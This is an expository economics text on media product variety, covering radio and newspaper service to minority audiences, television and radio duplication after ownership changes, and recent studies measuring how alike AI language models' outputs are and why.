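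Black, white and Hispanic audiences listened to very different stations. Black-targeted formats accounted for 61% of Black listening but about 3% of white listening. Country accounted for 12% of white listening and less than 2% of Black listening. Spanish-language stations accounted for 46% of Hispanic listening and almost no non-Hispanic listening.

Waldfogel then used regressions to estimate how stations and listening varied with the size of each group, controlling for region and how many people drove to work. Overall, a market with a million more people had about two more stations and one more format, and the share of people listening was 0.2 percentage points higher. The next table shows the estimates by group, with changes in listening in percentage points.

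| A million more people who are | Stations targeting that group | Stations targeting the other group | That group's listening | The other group's listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | +4.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Black | +6.9 | −12.8 | +2.7 | −0.6 |
| Non-Hispanic | +3.1 | −0.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Hispanic | +5.6 | −2.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 |

There is strong evidence that each group had more stations targeted at it where more of its members lived. But more white people meant slightly fewer Black-targeted stations, and more non-Hispanic people meant slightly fewer Hispanic-targeted ones. A Black listener therefore gained little from living in a large city unless many other Black people lived there.

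The evidence on listening is weaker. The gain is statistically significant for white listeners but only marginally so for Black listeners, and the changes in Hispanic and non-Hispanic listening are not significant. No group has a statistically significant effect on another's listening. The headings of the Hispanic and non-Hispanic columns appear to be swapped in Waldfogel's paper, so the table above follows the paper's text.

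The estimated loss of 12.8 white-targeted stations is for a million more Black residents, while an average market has only 80,000. For 100,000 more, the estimate implies about 0.7 more Black-targeted stations and 1.3 fewer white-targeted ones. Waldfogel's explanation resembles the fruit example. Where there were no Black-targeted stations, Black listeners had to choose other stations, but where there were four or more, only about 37% of Black listening went to other formats. General stations could therefore lose much of their audience when Black-targeted ones opened. White listeners never had to settle in the same way, because every market had at least seven white-targeted stations.

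A shortage of frequencies in the largest cities is a simpler explanation, but it is unlikely to be the whole one, because Waldfogel found similar results in a sample limited to markets with fewer than 750,000 people. Many of the largest Black populations live in the largest cities, so a researcher using a straight-line estimate could mistake the effect of a shortage there for an effect of Black population.

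Waldfogel also asked whether people listened more when more stations targeted their group. Because stations may open where people already listen a lot, Waldfogel used the size of each group to predict how many stations a market would have. On this estimate, each additional Black-targeted station raised Black listening by about 0.8 percentage points. Waldfogel concluded that stations aimed at the other group had no effect, but the same estimates show Black listening rising by about 0.2 points with each white-targeted station, which is just statistically significant. White-targeted stations may therefore have had some value for Black listeners, though much less than Black-targeted ones.

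### What a single year can and cannot show

This evidence compares different cities in one year, so Waldfogel did not observe whether stations closed after a group moved into a city. Cities with large Black populations may differ in income, commuting or the history of their radio licenses, and any of these could affect both stations and listening. To account for stations choosing where to locate, Waldfogel assumes that a group's size affects its listening only through the stations it attracts, which the data cannot confirm.

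The data also cannot separate the effect of small audiences from the effect of discrimination. Waldfogel's mechanism would leave small groups with fewer stations even if every broadcaster treated all listeners alike. But in the 1990s some advertisers refused to buy time on stations with Black or Spanish-language formats, or paid them less for an audience of the same size. Those stations would have needed more listeners than others to survive.

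Listening is also a poor measure of how much people lose by settling for a second choice. In the two markets without a Black-targeted station, 17.3% of Black residents were listening in an average quarter-hour, compared with 18.4% in markets with four or more. Most listeners evidently kept the radio on either way, but the figures do not measure how much more they enjoyed the stations meant for them, so we cannot tell from the study whether there were too few minority stations. Waldfogel accepts that having fewer stations for small groups may be efficient if another station would cost more than its listeners would gain.

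### Fewer newspapers and larger markets

A parallel study of daily newspapers covered more than 10,000 zip codes in 269 American metropolitan areas. Black residents were more likely to buy a paper where the Black population was larger and less likely where the white population was larger. White readership rose with the white population and did not depend on the Black population. The researchers had no sales figures by race, so they inferred these patterns from the racial makeup of each zip code. Comparisons of zip codes within the same metropolitan area, which remove many differences between cities, confirmed that a larger population of either group raised that group's readership more than the other's.

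Most areas had only one or two daily papers, so a group's size mainly affected what those papers covered. Where Black residents made up more of the population, papers assigned more of their reporters to entertainment, lifestyle and sports, topics also emphasized by the papers more popular with Black readers. A small group could therefore be served less well even if no paper closed, because the only paper in town shifted its coverage toward other readers' interests.

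Combining small groups into a larger market can help serve them. In 1999 Waldfogel pointed to a company that planned to broadcast 100 radio channels by satellite across the United States, including one for Spanish-language rock. A fan in Fargo could then listen to that channel even if Fargo had too few fans to support a local station.

Newspapers show why a larger market may add less variety than this suggests. If a daily paper had cost the same to produce everywhere, the Chicago area, with 8 million people, could have supported 53 papers the size of Fargo's only daily. It had about five, adjusted for their unequal sizes. The average Chicago paper, weighted by circulation, had 50 pages and a staff of 150 reporters and editors, compared with 28 pages and a staff of 20 in Fargo. Chicago's publishers had spent much of the revenue from their larger audience on bigger papers, which raised the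 amount that any paper for a smaller group would have to spend to compete on quality.

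## Did stations duplicate in practice, and what happened when ownership or channel numbers changed?

Suppose three television networks each show an hour of comedy, an hour of drama and an hour of news every evening. If they all use the same order, viewers have only one type of program available at any time, but if they stagger the programs, viewers can always choose among all three. Each network shows the same mix in both cases, so whether the staggered networks duplicate each other depends on whether we compare them hour by hour or over the whole evening.

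### Ways of measuring duplication

McDonald and Lin (2004), in *The Effect of New Networks on U.S. Television Diversity*, favor a measure called Simpson's D, which is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each program type's share of the schedule. D is the chance that two programs picked at random belong to different types. In the example, each type has a third of the schedule, so D is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67, whichever order the networks choose. Economists also use the sum of the squares alone, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, for which a higher number means less variety.

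*Program Diversity and the Program Selection Process on Broadcast Network Television* (Einstein 2002), a paper for the FCC, adds two simpler measures. The top-three index subtracts the combined percentage of the three most common program types from 100. The horizontal index is the average number of different program types viewers can choose from in a half-hour. In the example, the horizontal index is 1 if the networks use the same order and 3 if they stagger their programs. Of these measures, only the horizontal index captures program duplication in the strict sense, because the others ignore which programs air at the same time.

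All of them depend on how finely the researcher divides programs into types. Einstein used 22 categories, including several kinds of drama, and the top-three index never fell below 30. With broader groups, drama, films and comedy filled 92% of prime time in the 1974–75 season, which gives an index of only 8.

Radio format labels have the same problem. *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2001) used a trade directory that sorted stations into 46 formats in 1997. The paper also compared the 30 most-played songs in different formats. Rock and alternative shared 14 songs, while country and jazz shared none with any other format. A station that moves from rock to jazz therefore adds more variety than one that moves from rock to alternative, but a count of formats doesn't distinguish between the two moves.

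Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, compared what stations played instead of relying on their format labels. For pairs of stations in the same city and format, Sweeting calculated the share of each station's songs that came from artists the other did not play at all that week. The average was 55% for separately owned stations. Stations that look like duplicates in a count of formats therefore played quite different music.

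Sweeting's preferred measure also accounts for how often stations play each artist. If one station gives 90% of its songs to artist X and 10% to artist Y, and another does the reverse, they play the same artists but sound very different. Sweeting treats each playlist as an arrow whose direction depends on its mix of artists, and measures the angle between the arrows as a fraction of a right angle. These two stations would score 0.86, where 0 means identical playlists and 1 means no artists in common.

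### Prime time on three networks

Einstein examined the fall prime-time schedules of ABC, CBS and NBC from 1966 to 1974 and from 1989 to 2002. Until 1974 the horizontal index, the average number of different program types the networks offered at the same time, never fell below 2.6, so the three networks must have offered three different types at least 60% of the time. They duplicated each other more in the 1990s, and the index fell to its low of 2.14 in 1997, when situation comedies filled 30% of prime time and crime dramas 25%.

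In Steiner's model, a second station copies the first only if the most popular type has more than twice the audience of the next. With 22 narrow types, one type probably did not often have so large a lead, so the early figures may not contradict Steiner's prediction that a few stations will all pursue the largest audience.

Einstein mainly set out to test FCC rules that limited the networks' financial interest in the programs they showed. The FCC had expected a wider range of producers to supply a wider range of programs. Instead, the top-three index fell by ten points between 1970 and 1971, the first full year of the rules. In 1973, films, crime dramas and situation comedies filled 69% of prime time. The FCC repealed the rules in 1995, and by 2001 the index was almost back to its late-1960s peak, even though far fewer companies were making the programs. The six largest suppliers provided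 82% of prime time in 2002, up from 48% in 1989.

Einstein concludes that the rules were ineffective. The figures better support a weaker claim, that having more producers does not guarantee more types of program. Hollywood was just starting to release films to the networks in the early 1970s, and the FCC had also shortened prime time, so variety might have fallen even without the rules. No group of networks was exempt from the rules, so there was no comparison group.

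These indices can also rise when networks copy each other. In 2000 the game show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* took ABC from last place to first in the ratings, and ABC began showing it four times a week. The other networks responded with their own game shows, but only NBC's *The Weakest Link* had similar success. Because game shows had been missing from prime time, this imitation made the schedule more diverse by Einstein's measures. Diversity by those measures fell again when the game shows disappeared in 2002.

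### Radio after the Telecommunications Act of 1996

The best evidence on ownership comes from a change in the law that affected some cities much more than others. Before 1996, FCC rules let one company own at most three or four radio stations in a local market. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 raised the limit to five in markets with fewer than 15 stations and to eight in markets with 45 or more. It also removed the national limit of 20 AM and 20 FM stations per company.

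Companies could therefore consolidate most in the largest markets. Berry and Waldfogel compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997, and the table shows the average changes.

| Stations received in 1993 | Markets | Change in owners | Change in stations | Change in formats | Change in formats per station |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 55 | −0.33 | +3.94 | +2.73 | +0.004 |
| 15 to 29 | 149 | −3.56 | +3.44 | +3.39 | +0.065 |
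| 30 or more | 39 | −8.95 | +1.15 | +4.18 | +0.104 |

The markets that lost the most owners gained the fewest stations but the most formats. This pattern could be misleading if companies bought stations mainly in cities where radio was changing anyway. Berry and Waldfogel therefore estimated the effect of ownership using only the changes predicted by a market's size, which determined the legal limit on how many stations a company could own there. They estimated that each lost owner meant about 0.3 fewer additional stations and 0.15 more formats. The average market lost 3.7 owners, which implies about 1.2 fewer stations and half a format more than it would otherwise have had.

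The effect on stations held up in every check, but the increase in the total number of formats did not. That increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Berry and Waldfogel used population instead of the legal size bands to predict consolidation. When they subtracted the trend from before the Act, using the 158 markets with data from 1989, the effect on formats fell to almost zero. The safest conclusion is that consolidation held back the growth in stations without reducing the number of formats. In that case, formats per station would rise even if no owner introduced a new format, because fewer stations would be repeating formats that a city already had.

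### Why owners kept their stations close together

Berry and Waldfogel also found that two stations in the same city were slightly less likely to have the same format if one company owned both, but much more likely to have similar formats. About 28% of jointly owned pairs had similar but not identical formats, compared with 18% of pairs with different owners. Some of this may reflect expertise, since a company that knows rock music can run several kinds of rock station. But that expertise would also help a company in different cities, and the figure for stations that one company owned in different cities was only 22%.

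They suggest that owners were filling gaps that a rival might otherwise have entered. Their example places stations on a line like Hotelling's. Suppose listeners tune in less the further a station is from their ideal, and a station needs 17% of all possible listening to cover its costs. An owner with two stations would reach the most listeners by placing them at 25 and 75, but a newcomer at 50 could then attract 18.75% and make a profit. If the owner moves the stations to 29 and 71, the newcomer can attract only 16.6% and stays away. The move leaves listeners at the edges further from their nearest station.

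The pattern was stronger in larger markets, where a smaller gap can support a newcomer. The trade press called one New York group of stations aimed at female listeners a "Wall of Women." Berry and Waldfogel admit that savings from selling advertising jointly could also explain why one company's local stations were so similar, but these savings do not readily explain why the similarity increased with market size.

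### What merging stations did to their playlists

Sweeting studied the years after most of these mergers, using logs of the songs that 1,094 music stations played between April 1998 and December 2001. The main comparison covers 688 pairs of stations in the same city and format, with 46 changes between separate and common ownership.

When two stations came under one owner, their playlists became less alike. The share of each station's songs that were by artists the other did not play rose by about seven percentage points. Most of the change happened within six months of the merger, and there was no sign of it beforehand, which makes it more likely that the merger caused it. The owner benefited from the change, since the two stations' combined audience rose by about 3% on average.

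However, at least one of the merged stations usually became more like a competitor instead of playing music that no other station offered. It gave about six percentage points more of its playlist to artists the competitor also played. This finding rests on only 28 changes of ownership and is statistically weaker, but the audience figures are consistent with it, because other stations in the same format lost as much audience as the merged stations gained. The total number of artists on the air in a city's format did not change significantly unless one company came to own all the stations in the sample. In that case the number rose by 7%, so a company behaved like Steiner's single owner only when it had no competitors left in the format.

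Sweeting also tested Hotelling's prediction that two rivals will both move to the middle. If they did, two rival stations in one city should sound about as alike as two stations in different cities of the same region that each have a format to themselves, since those would also choose the middle. The rivals were less alike, so separately owned stations avoided each other to some extent even before any merger, though less than stations with a common owner did.

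Berry and Waldfogel's results and Sweeting's can both be true, because they measured different things. Suppose stations A and B each play half classic rock and half new rock, while a rival, C, plays only classic rock. A and B merge, and the new owner moves all the new rock to A and all the classic rock to B. A and B now have nothing in common, but B has become a copy of C. A directory might relabel A as an alternative station, which would add a format to the city even though listeners can hear only the same music as before.

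Mergers may also have pushed competitors into other formats. Sweeting found that after a merger, the number of competing stations in the format fell by an average of 0.36, from a typical level of 2.6. If some of the stations that left chose formats new to the city, the number of formats could have risen while variety within the original format stayed the same. The measured change in the number of formats also depends on how they are classified. According to Sweeting, the FCC used a different classification and found that the number of formats had grown more slowly in large markets after the Act, the opposite of what Berry and Waldfogel reported.

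### Were there too many stations?

A slowdown in new stations is a loss only if those stations would have been worth having. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2015), in *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, estimated the best number of stations in 163 markets, counting only the benefits to stations and advertisers minus the cost of running the stations. By this measure, the best number in most formats was 50% to 60% lower than the actual number. For example, the average market had 2.1 country stations, when about one would have been best.

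The study estimated costs by assuming that stations stay open only if they make money. If a city has three rock stations, running one must cost no more than each of the three earns and at least as much as a fourth would earn. The study then predicted how many people would still listen to radio if a station closed. Many would switch to a similar station, so advertisers would lose little and society would save the closed station's running costs.

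The estimated excess of stations depends heavily on how much variety a model allows for. Berry and colleagues applied an older model, which treats all stations as equally different from one another, to the same data and estimated that there were four times as many stations as there should have been. When they allowed for formats, the estimate fell to about twice as many, because a station with a different format attracts people who would otherwise not be listening.

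The 50% to 60% figure leaves out what the programs were worth to listeners, who paid nothing for them. Because of this omission, the planner would gain by making a high-quality mainstream station worse in 72 of the 90 markets that had one. Berry and colleagues use separate calculations to argue that there would probably still be too many stations if the value to listeners were included, but these calculations depend on assumed values for listening.

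The study also could not detect a missing format. If a city had no Spanish-language station, Berry and colleagues set the best number of such stations there to zero. Their results are therefore strong evidence that cities had more country and rock stations than advertisers needed, but they do not show whether minority tastes went unserved. Spence and Owen's argument that the market neglects small audiences with strong preferences could still be correct in those cities.

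### Adding television networks

The number of American television channels grew enormously after 1980. McDonald and Lin examined the programs in the ratings company Nielsen's annual summaries between 1986 and 2000, when Fox, UPN, the WB and PAX joined the three older networks. The number of programs in the summaries rose from 81 to 196. Simpson's D rose from 0.79 to 0.82, which was statistically significant but small given that the number of programs more than doubled.

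The increase came from the new networks, whose combined schedule scored 0.84. The score for the older three did not change significantly, going from 0.79 to 0.77. McDonald and Lin had expected a decline, because earlier research suggested that television networks offer more variety when they compete harder with each other but fall back on proven programs when outsiders such as cable channels arrive. McDonald and Lin left out specialized channels like the Food Network, which did not appear in Nielsen's summaries, so they probably understate how much choice grew for cable subscribers.

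The older networks duplicated each other more in the 1990s, even as viewers' options multiplied. Einstein suggests this happened because music and variety shows had largely moved to cable channels such as MTV and Comedy Central, which offered them all day. The networks then had less to gain from these programs and concentrated on drama and comedy. As a result, viewers with only an antenna had less choice among the three networks at any given hour than in 1970, even though those with cable could have more choice overall.

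### Local news

Local television news is a good test of duplication because stations have to choose between news and entertainment in the early evening. Baker and George (2015), in *The News Hour*, estimated how many people would have watched television under different schedules between 5 and 8 p.m. in the 101 largest American markets in February 2010. They found that total viewing would have been highest if the average market had shown about ten more half-hours of local news a day, or roughly one more per station. Total viewing would have risen by about 9%, and the share of households watching local news would have risen from 5% to 8.5%.

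Part of the shortfall arose because advertisers paid more to reach entertainment viewers. But in 83% of the markets, stations and advertisers would also have been better off with more news. If every station is showing entertainment, one that switches to news may lose money even when the stations gain as a group, because its former viewers move to its rivals and raise their revenue. This is very close to the situation Steiner described, with local news as the neglected type.

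However, the result depends on the method and the hours studied. In a preliminary draft with the same main title, Baker and George (2010) found a slight oversupply of local news from the viewers' point of view. The draft used one week of data and stopped at 7 p.m., while most of the shortfall in the final study occurred between 7 and 8. Baker and George also changed their statistical method between versions. The evidence that stations neglected local news is therefore much stronger for 7 to 8 p.m. than for the early evening as a whole.

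Cable seems to have increased the supply of local news indirectly. When each city had only a few stations, networks paid them well to carry national entertainment, and a station gave up a lot of money by showing local news instead. Cable gave networks another way to reach viewers and drew audiences away from local stations, so networks became less willing to pay them. Baker and George think this is probably why stations now show more local news than they did before cable.

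### Why expensive popular programs survived

Waterman (2001), in *Internet TV*, used the history of cable and videocassettes to predict how online television would develop. Video stores carried a vast number of obscure films and instructional tapes, but most of the revenue came from the major studios' theatrical films. On basic cable, most drama viewing was of old films and programs that had already appeared elsewhere, although Waterman's cable figures date from the 1980s. Both cases count against some people's expectation that unlimited channels would replace mass entertainment with thousands of specialized programs.

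Waterman's explanation is that each new outlet gives the owner of a popular program another chance to sell it. A studio could release a film in theaters, then on video, pay television and finally broadcast television, charging less at each stage. The extra revenue justified a larger budget, which attracted a larger audience. In 2000 an average major studio film cost about $55 million, an hour of network drama $1.5 million to $2 million, and a three-to-five-minute episode made for the web only $10,000 to $20,000. Television producers, like Chicago's newspaper publishers, spent much of the gain from a larger market on more expensive products, and small audiences could not pay for programs of the same quality.

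More channels could also mean more showings of the same program. In 1999 NBC began sharing *Law & Order: Special Victims Unit* with the cable channel USA, which showed each episode nine days later. Einstein describes the arrangement as a way to recover production costs sooner. The repeats helped people who had missed an episode, but they used airtime on a second channel without adding a new program.

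Advertising supported specialized channels less than many had hoped. In principle, advertisers should pay more per viewer for a channel whose audience closely matches their customers, and some channels, including MTV, succeeded this way. But on average, according to Waterman, cable networks charged about 25% less per thousand viewers than the major broadcast networks, apparently because cable reached fewer homes. Specialized channels therefore often had smaller audiences and earned less per viewer.

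### Cable news takes sides

Political news may be the clearest case of more channels leading to more distinct ones. For decades, most Americans got their national television news from three networks that aimed at a general audience. CNN, which began broadcasting news around the clock in 1980, did much the same. Fox News and MSNBC started in 1996. Fox built a conservative audience, and in the following decade MSNBC turned increasingly to liberal hosts.

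Steiner's reasoning predicts this sequence even if viewers' opinions don't change. Take Spitzer's 700 moderate, 150 liberal and 150 conservative viewers, and suppose this time that they watch only the news they prefer. The first four channels would all be moderate, since each would get 175 viewers. A fifth moderate channel would get only 140, so the fifth channel would do better to serve either the liberals or the conservatives and get 150. The sixth would serve the other group.

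The number of channels can't be the whole explanation, because other changes happened around the same time. In 1987 the FCC stopped requiring broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. Cable companies also paid news channels a monthly fee for each subscriber, so a channel benefited from having viewers who would be angry to lose it, as well as from having many viewers. A prime-time audience of two or three million, roughly 1% of the population, was enough to make Fox the most-watched cable news channel.

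Some newer channels have sought viewers who already had a channel. One America News and Newsmax, which both launched television channels in the 2010s, went after the conservative audience that Fox already served.

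## How alike are competing AI models in style and content, and why?

As with radio playlists, estimates of how alike AI models are depend on what researchers compare. The best-known estimate comes from Jiang and colleagues. They put 100 of the 26,070 open-ended requests they had collected to more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. A separate model then turned every answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like the arrows Sweeting used for playlists. Embeddings of texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

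The average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues write the first two figures as 71% and 82%, but they are not the percentage of words or ideas that the models shared. Asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models also produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, though both belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. Repeated answers from a single model were often even more alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

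### How much of the likeness comes from the question

Two answers to the same question share a subject and a language, and often a length and tone, whoever writes them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford raise this objection in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They argue that a fair test would use answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". They obtained the answers of 43 models from Jiang's team and sorted them by idea in two ways, by grouping their embeddings and by having a language model label each answer's main idea. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 when sorted by embedding and 0.70 when sorted by label.

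The least similar pairs of models in the original study had an average similarity of 0.71, which alone is no evidence that their answers contained the same ideas. Scores near 0.82 are harder to explain without shared ideas, because between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a method meant to increase variety. But both answers in each of those pairs came from the same model, so the difference is better evidence of repetition within models than of similarity between them.

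Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight different models. Schaeffer and colleagues note that this number would be 1 if each model's answers formed a separate group, and about 22 if similarity did not depend on which model wrote them. Eight is closer to 1 than to 22, but nobody knows what number 25 truly varied writers would produce.

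When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of answers, rivers and weavers, but Schaeffer's team found only one. They labeled 2,150 of the original answers, and 90% compared time to a river and 3% to weaving. In 750 new answers from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 80.5% used the river. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of human writers might have favored the river too. Schaeffer's team tried to check this with a small survey, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from AI.

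Users can get some variety by asking for it. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to think of the metaphor most models would write and then choose another. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not reliably increase.

### Models compared with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people. The researchers selected 390 requests in 13 languages from a collection of requests and answers written by volunteers. Each request had about three human answers, and the researchers had 23 downloadable models answer every request 50 times. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the people were. The other eight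 pairs all included one of two very small models whose writing in languages other than English often became incoherent.

Models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, one of the three languages the models translated into worst. In general, the better a model translated into a language, the more its repeated answers resembled one another compared with people's answers. This pattern suggests that models will not necessarily become more varied as they improve, though Davey and colleagues do not claim that competence caused the loss of variety.

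Repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, so switching models added more variety than asking the same model again, but less than asking another person. The human figure is also lower than the 0.70 Schaeffer found for model answers with different ideas, and both studies used the same embedding model. Models may therefore share a way of writing that makes even their different ideas look alike, although the two studies used different requests.

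Length could explain part of the gap, since the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Some volunteers may also have put in more effort than others. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between people and a single model's repeated answers hardly changed, but they did not repeat the comparison between different models with the shortened answers. Ten of their 13 languages are European, and they tested no closed models.

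### The same content in different words

Embedding similarity compares two texts with a single score. To check what that score leaves out, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. The raters' overall judgments depended mostly on meaning but also on form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.42 with their ratings of meaning and no significant correlation with their ratings of form. A measure that matched the two answers sentence by sentence had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings of meaning.

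Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 of Jiang's open-ended requests, after removing any instructions about style. They collected at least 30 usable answers to each request from each model and applied 25 measures, covering everything from vocabulary and grammar to headings and closing phrases. They expressed each measure as a distance, so that a larger number means less alike, and calculated a normalized score:

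N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average distance between two answers from one model to the same request, and D_inter is the average distance when the answers come from different models. D_random is the distance between answers picked at random from all models and requests. N is 1 if switching models changes the answer no more than asking the same model again, and 0 if two models' answers to the same request are as far apart as random answers.

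| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 21.57 | 38.18 | 46.46 | 0.332 |
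| Opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Closing phrase | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

For embeddings, N is (0.895 − 0.176)/(0.895 − 0.101), or 0.905. BLEU, a measure designed for machine translation, counts the short runs of words that two texts share, and its N is only 0.341. Models reuse some of their own phrases from one answer to the next but share far fewer with other models. They differ most in how they begin and end an answer.

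The score for embeddings is high partly because random pairs usually concern different subjects. Two models' answers were 74% further apart than two answers from one model, but this difference looks small compared with the distance between, say, a motto and a paragraph about oxygen. Schaeffer's different-idea pairs suggest a stricter reference distance of about 0.30, and using that instead of 0.895 would lower N to about 0.62. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different embedding models, but it supports Qiu and colleagues' advice to use N to rank the measures, not as an absolute amount of likeness.

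How much one model duplicates another therefore depends on what the user wants. A user tired of long answers full of headings can find a model that writes differently, but one looking for an unusual bakery name gains little from a second model that suggests the same names in a different style.

### Are models becoming more alike?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used Jiang's 100 requests and a psychological test that asks for original uses of everyday objects. They grouped the models by release date and, within each group, measured the distance between embeddings of answers from different companies' models. The average distance on the original-uses test fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On Jiang's requests it fell only from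 about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both declines persisted in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, which varied the choice of model from each company.

Qiu and colleagues studied a similar period but reached a different conclusion. They took one model a year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five families of downloadable models, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. A given model's repeated answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. But the models became less like one another on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly in that comparison.

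The two studies agree where they measured the same thing. Qiu and colleagues also found that the distance between different models' embeddings fell by 10%. But over the same two years, the distance in sentence-by-sentence matching rose by 9.6% and differences in closing phrases more than doubled, although models became more alike in their use of lists. The newer models were apparently closer in the general meaning of their answers but further apart in the specific things they included.

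The count of 14 out of 21 should not settle the question, because it gives a change in closing phrases the same weight as a change in content. The sentence-level result matters more, since that measure came closer to people's judgments of meaning. But Patel and colleagues studied many more models, about half of them closed, while Qiu and colleagues' comparison over time covered 15 downloadable models of varying sizes. Qiu and colleagues also did not use the unusual-uses test, on which Patel's team found by far the larger decline. The evidence that individual models are becoming more repetitive is fairly good, but it is still unclear whether competing models are converging on the same specific ideas.

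### Causes that do not depend on competition

AI models learn from much of the same text. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), a study of how different models represent the same concepts internally, acknowledges that completely independent training data is unattainable at today's scale. Models might also become alike because their data describe the same world, just as two accurate maps of a city resemble each other. The study does not resolve how to separate this effect from that of shared text.

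Models may also learn similar habits if developers choose similar examples for supervised fine-tuning, usually the first stage of post-training. A later stage, preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a metaphor comparing time to a river and 40% prefer one comparing it to a thief. A model that always writes "time is a river" will get a higher average rating than one that alternates between the two, so training for the highest average rating can turn a modest majority preference into a nearly universal answer. The result resembles broadcast stations all competing for the majority audience, but it could occur even if a developer had no competitors.

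Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of hundreds of answers and pairs of answers, and found that people often do disagree in this way. When they disagreed, the automated scoring systems that developers use in training matched the average human rating less well. Raters may also favor conventional text, a bias that more ratings would not remove. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer text that a model was already likely to produce before post-training, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

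Developers also train models on the output of other companies' models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data, fine-tuned one version of its Olmo 3 model on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For another version, it used material from several sources, including OpenAI's GPT models. A model trained on another model's output may pick up its habits as well as its skills, and two models trained on output from the same source may resemble each other.

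### Evidence that separates the causes

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the likeness begins in pre-training. They examined two families of models at successive stages of post-training and found that each model's repeated answers were already very similar to one another after supervised fine-tuning, with later stages adding only a little. To test whether fine-tuning had created this similarity, they took a version of Meta's Llama that had only been pre-trained and trained it on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these were metaphors, but none were about the five topics they planned to test. The model still favored particular comparisons for most of the topics, such as comparing time to a river.

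They then tried to teach the model a new comparison, between time and a sandwich. Adding one example had no effect, and the river remained the most common choice. The model learned the new comparison only when they repeated the example five to seven times, whereas a single example of an already popular comparison made it more common. They also found that models without any post-training repeated themselves when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help." With that opening, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of answers, while the Olmo and Qwen models most often chose a thief. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

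This is good evidence that pre-training can produce shared preferences, at least for metaphors on five topics. It does not rule out rivals' outputs as a cause, because internet text now includes a lot of chatbot writing. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen many assistant-style answers in pre-training. They also found that word frequency in the pre-training data alone did not predict which comparison a model would favor.

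In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) put more weight on the training examples developers choose. They followed several versions of Olmo 3 across 15 kinds of task. The version that learned from QwQ and DeepSeek lost 62% of the original model's variety of meaning during supervised fine-tuning and little afterwards. The version with a broader mix of examples lost 38% in fine-tuning and another 23 percentage points in preference optimization. Both ended with a little over a third of the original variety. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

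Fortier and colleagues could answer that the last group never learned the assistant's manner, which brings out preferences already present in the model. The comparison between the first two versions is also imperfect, because the Allen Institute built the second from the first one's fine-tuned model. Some of the lost variety was also not worth keeping. On tasks with checkable answers, some of it was mistakes. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred the two fully trained versions' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement-only versions' stories only about half the time.

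Other research has found different effects from fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference optimization reduced it. The findings may differ partly because fine-tuning has no fixed effect. In the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, it raised or lowered variety toward the level in the training examples, depending on the model and the data.

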